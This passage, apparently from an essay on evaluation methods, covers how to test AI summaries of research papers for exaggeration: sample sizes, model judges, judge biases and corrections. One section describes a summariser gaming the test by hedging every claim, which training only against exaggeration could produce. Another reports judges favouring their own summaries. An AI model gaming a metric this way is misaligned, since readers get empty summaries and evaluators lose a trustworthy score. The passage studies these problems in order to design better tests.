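Suppose 98% of the same system's claims are supported, and 95% of its summaries keep the original claim strength or lower it. The system keeps 91% of the important qualifiers, and 72% of its summaries avoid broadening the main finding. The four figures average 89%, which hides the weaker result on broadening. Another system that scored 89% on every measure would have the same average but would broaden the main finding in only 11 of every 100 summaries, instead of 28.

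Opposite errors can also cancel out within one measure, as they did with certainty. A system that broadened 45 findings and narrowed 20 would have the same net rate of 25 points as the first system, but would get the scope wrong in 65 summaries instead of 31.

### How many papers the test needs

Smaller differences require more papers. The usual formula is:

n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²))² ÷ d²

D is the share of summaries that change the scope in either direction, and d is the net rate as a proportion. The 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Medical researchers use the same kind of calculation to compare two tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*.

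| Broadened | Narrowed | Net rate | Papers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 3% | 25 points | about 37 |
| 15% | 5% | 10 points | about 155 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | about 470 |
| 15% | 10% | 5 points | about 780 |

The last two rows have the same net rate, but the last needs far more papers because more changes cancel out. A pilot with 50 papers would give a rough value for D. The free program G\*Power can then do the calculation, as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains.

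### Human coders and model judges

Coding hundreds of papers by hand takes a long time. If reading a paper and coding its two summaries takes an hour, two coders need a combined 200 hours for 100 papers and 1,560 hours for 780. Finding good coders takes work too. Of the 787 people who tried to qualify as raters for Liu and colleagues, only 167 passed.

A *model judge*, a language model that grades texts, is much cheaper. In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o review all 290 papers submitted to a computing conference. A full run took about two and a half hours and cost $104 on average, or 36 cents per paper. But the papers it accepted overlapped with the human reviewers' choices by only 39%.

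Model judges do better when they compare summaries. When five models from 2026 judged which of two summaries was more faithful, they agreed with the majority of Liu and colleagues' human raters in 73% to 83% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. That may be good enough to rank systems, but a judge can recognise the better of two summaries without noticing that both exaggerate.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) makes a stronger case for models. Most of the models' ratings of the strength of evidence in cancer papers matched the experts' consensus or were one level away. On the seven-level causal scale, however, one level separates "might increase" from "can increase". The models also tended to name the same limitations, while the experts differed in which ones they noticed. Agreement among five models is therefore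 weaker evidence than agreement among five experts.

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that model judges match people best on qualities that people agree about. If two trained coders can't agree on what counts as broadening, using a model instead won't solve the problem.

### Confident wording and longer answers

A judge that rewards exaggeration would be useless for this test. Li and colleagues checked for this problem by adding sentences to one paper's abstract and conclusion, praising its contribution without giving any data. GPT-4o scored each version five times on a 100-point scale. The average rose from 85.8 to 88.4 with the added praise, but two of the five scores for that version were still 85, and chance could easily explain such a small difference between so few scores.

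Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence in *Style over Substance?*. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning papers in a more confident style and in a more hedged one, and told it to keep the findings the same. Six other models then reviewed each version separately. All six scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one, from 1.3 times as often for Gemini 3.5 Flash to seven times as often for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Based on Sonnet's scores, 21% of the papers would have been accepted only in the confident version, and 2.8% only in the hedged one.

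Most of this difference seems to be a penalty for hedging. All six models scored the hedged versions significantly below the original papers, while only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. But the confident versions were much closer to the originals in how much they hedged. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions had 0.8 and the hedged versions had 13.6. Some of the penalty may also be fair, because hedging a claim partly changes what it asserts.

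The models were reviewing whole papers, but style might affect their judgments less when they compare a summary with its source. Researchers can test this by giving a judge model pairs of summaries that differ only in whether they keep a hedge from the source. A judge that rates the version without the hedge higher is unsuitable.

Judges can also favour longer texts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student tests whether a "plain-writing mode" improves an AI system's answers. The judge's scores show no difference across 60 items, because the mode improves the answers but also shortens them. The scores agree well with people's (0.83, where 1 is perfect), so the student has no obvious reason to distrust them. The improvement shows up only after a correction based on human labels. Keeping summaries the same length removes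 this bias, but the example shows that good overall agreement can hide an error that affects one group more than another.

### Models that judge their own summaries

A model may also favour its own writing. This is hard to prove because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, its text may simply be better. Comparing its ratings with other judges' ratings of the same summaries helps to distinguish favouritism from a real difference in quality.

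When Liu and colleagues excluded each model's ratings of its own summaries, the judges rated human summaries 0.49 points more faithful than Claude Opus 4.6's on a five-point scale. Including Claude's own ratings reduced the lead to 0.26. Because Claude was one of five judges, it must have rated its own summaries more than a point higher than the other judges did on average. The same calculation gives a difference of about 0.3 points for Kimi-K2.5. Even with the models' ratings of their own work included, human summaries scored higher on faithfulness than those of every model.

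A model can also underrate its own summaries. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B did this, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own.

Excluding a model's own votes may not be enough, because judges may favour AI writing in general. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) analyses over 94,000 judgements and finds that models favoured AI summaries more strongly when they shared fewer phrases with the human versions, even if a small model had written them. Liu and colleagues' newer judges preferred human summaries overall, so the bias is not universal and each judge needs to be checked for it separately.

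### Correcting a model judge's counts

A practical compromise is to have two people code a random sample and a model code everything. The sample shows how often the model catches a broadened finding and how often it wrongly flags a faithful one. With those two rates, researchers can correct the total, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

corrected rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

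Suppose a judge catches 90% of summaries that broaden a finding and wrongly flags 10% of summaries that don't. If it flags 324 of 1,000 AI summaries, the corrected rate of broadening is (0.324 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 28%.

The judge's error rates may differ on human summaries. Suppose it still catches 90% of the broadened findings but wrongly flags only 4% of the others. If people broaden 12% of findings, it will flag about 14% of their summaries. Correcting that figure with the 10% false-alarm rate from the AI summaries would give about 5%, less than half the true rate, and make the AI system look worse by comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore warns against sharing one correction between the systems being compared unless the judge is about equally accurate on each.

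The human-coded sample must be large enough to estimate these rates. The 30 claims that people scored to check RIGOURATE would be far too few. If a judge wrongly flags three of 30 faithful summaries, its true false-alarm rate could be from about 3% to 26%. With 30 wrong flags among 300, the range narrows to about 7% to 14%.

The correction also applies only to totals and doesn't identify which labels are wrong. McNemar's test depends on the label for each paper, so researchers should run it on the summaries that people coded.

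### Hedging everything to get a perfect score

A system can game any test that counts only exaggeration. Here are two invented summaries of the dulaglutide trial:

- "In a 26-week trial, young people with type 2 diabetes who took dulaglutide weekly had better blood sugar control than those on placebo, but no change in body mass index."
- "Dulaglutide might possibly help with some aspects of diabetes in some young people, though more research may be needed."

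The second summary doesn't exaggerate, but someone could have written it before the trial began. Participants in Peters and colleagues' survey of generics made the same complaint about conclusions with "might". One wrote that it "doesn't need any study at all to say that", and another that such a claim "avoids stating anything at all".

Developers could produce a model that hedges every sentence without meaning to cheat, because hedging is an easy way for a model to succeed if it is trained only to avoid exaggeration. Liao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra already adds many redundant qualifications when asked to prepare a paragraph for peer review.

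The codes for scope and claim strength already record understatement as "narrowed" and "lowered", and researchers should report those counts as prominently as the others. But if an abstract exaggerates and the summary follows the paper's more modest results, the understatement is justified, and coders should mark the narrower claim as a correction.

The test needs a separate score for usefulness, because a summary can avoid mistakes by saying very little. Before reading the summaries, coders could list five facts a reader needs from each paper, such as the main result, its size, who took part, what the comparison was and the most important harm or limitation. They would then count how many of these each summary states clearly. Testing readers would measure usefulness better, but it costs more.

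This table gives invented results for three systems, each summarising the same 100 papers.

| System | Findings broadened | Findings narrowed | Key facts stated (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 3 | 4.0 |
| B | 0 | 70 | 1.2 |
| C | 9 | 7 | 4.1 |

B exaggerates least often, but all three columns together show that C is clearly the best choice for most readers. A developer who needs a simple ranking could exclude systems that average fewer than 3.5 key facts, then rank the rest by how many findings they broaden or narrow without good reason.

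A model judge's dislike of hedging is no substitute for these scores, because the judge may also penalise hedges that the source contains.

Summaries can become more careful without becoming less useful. Liu and colleagues asked models to check their drafts against the source for errors, unjustified statements and missing claims, then revise them. Before the revision, raters preferred the human summary to the model's 68% of the time for faithfulness and 71% for informativeness. Afterwards the figures were 64% and 69%, a slight improvement for the models on both. The comparison used only 120 source texts, so the gains could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the models had become more faithful by leaving things out.
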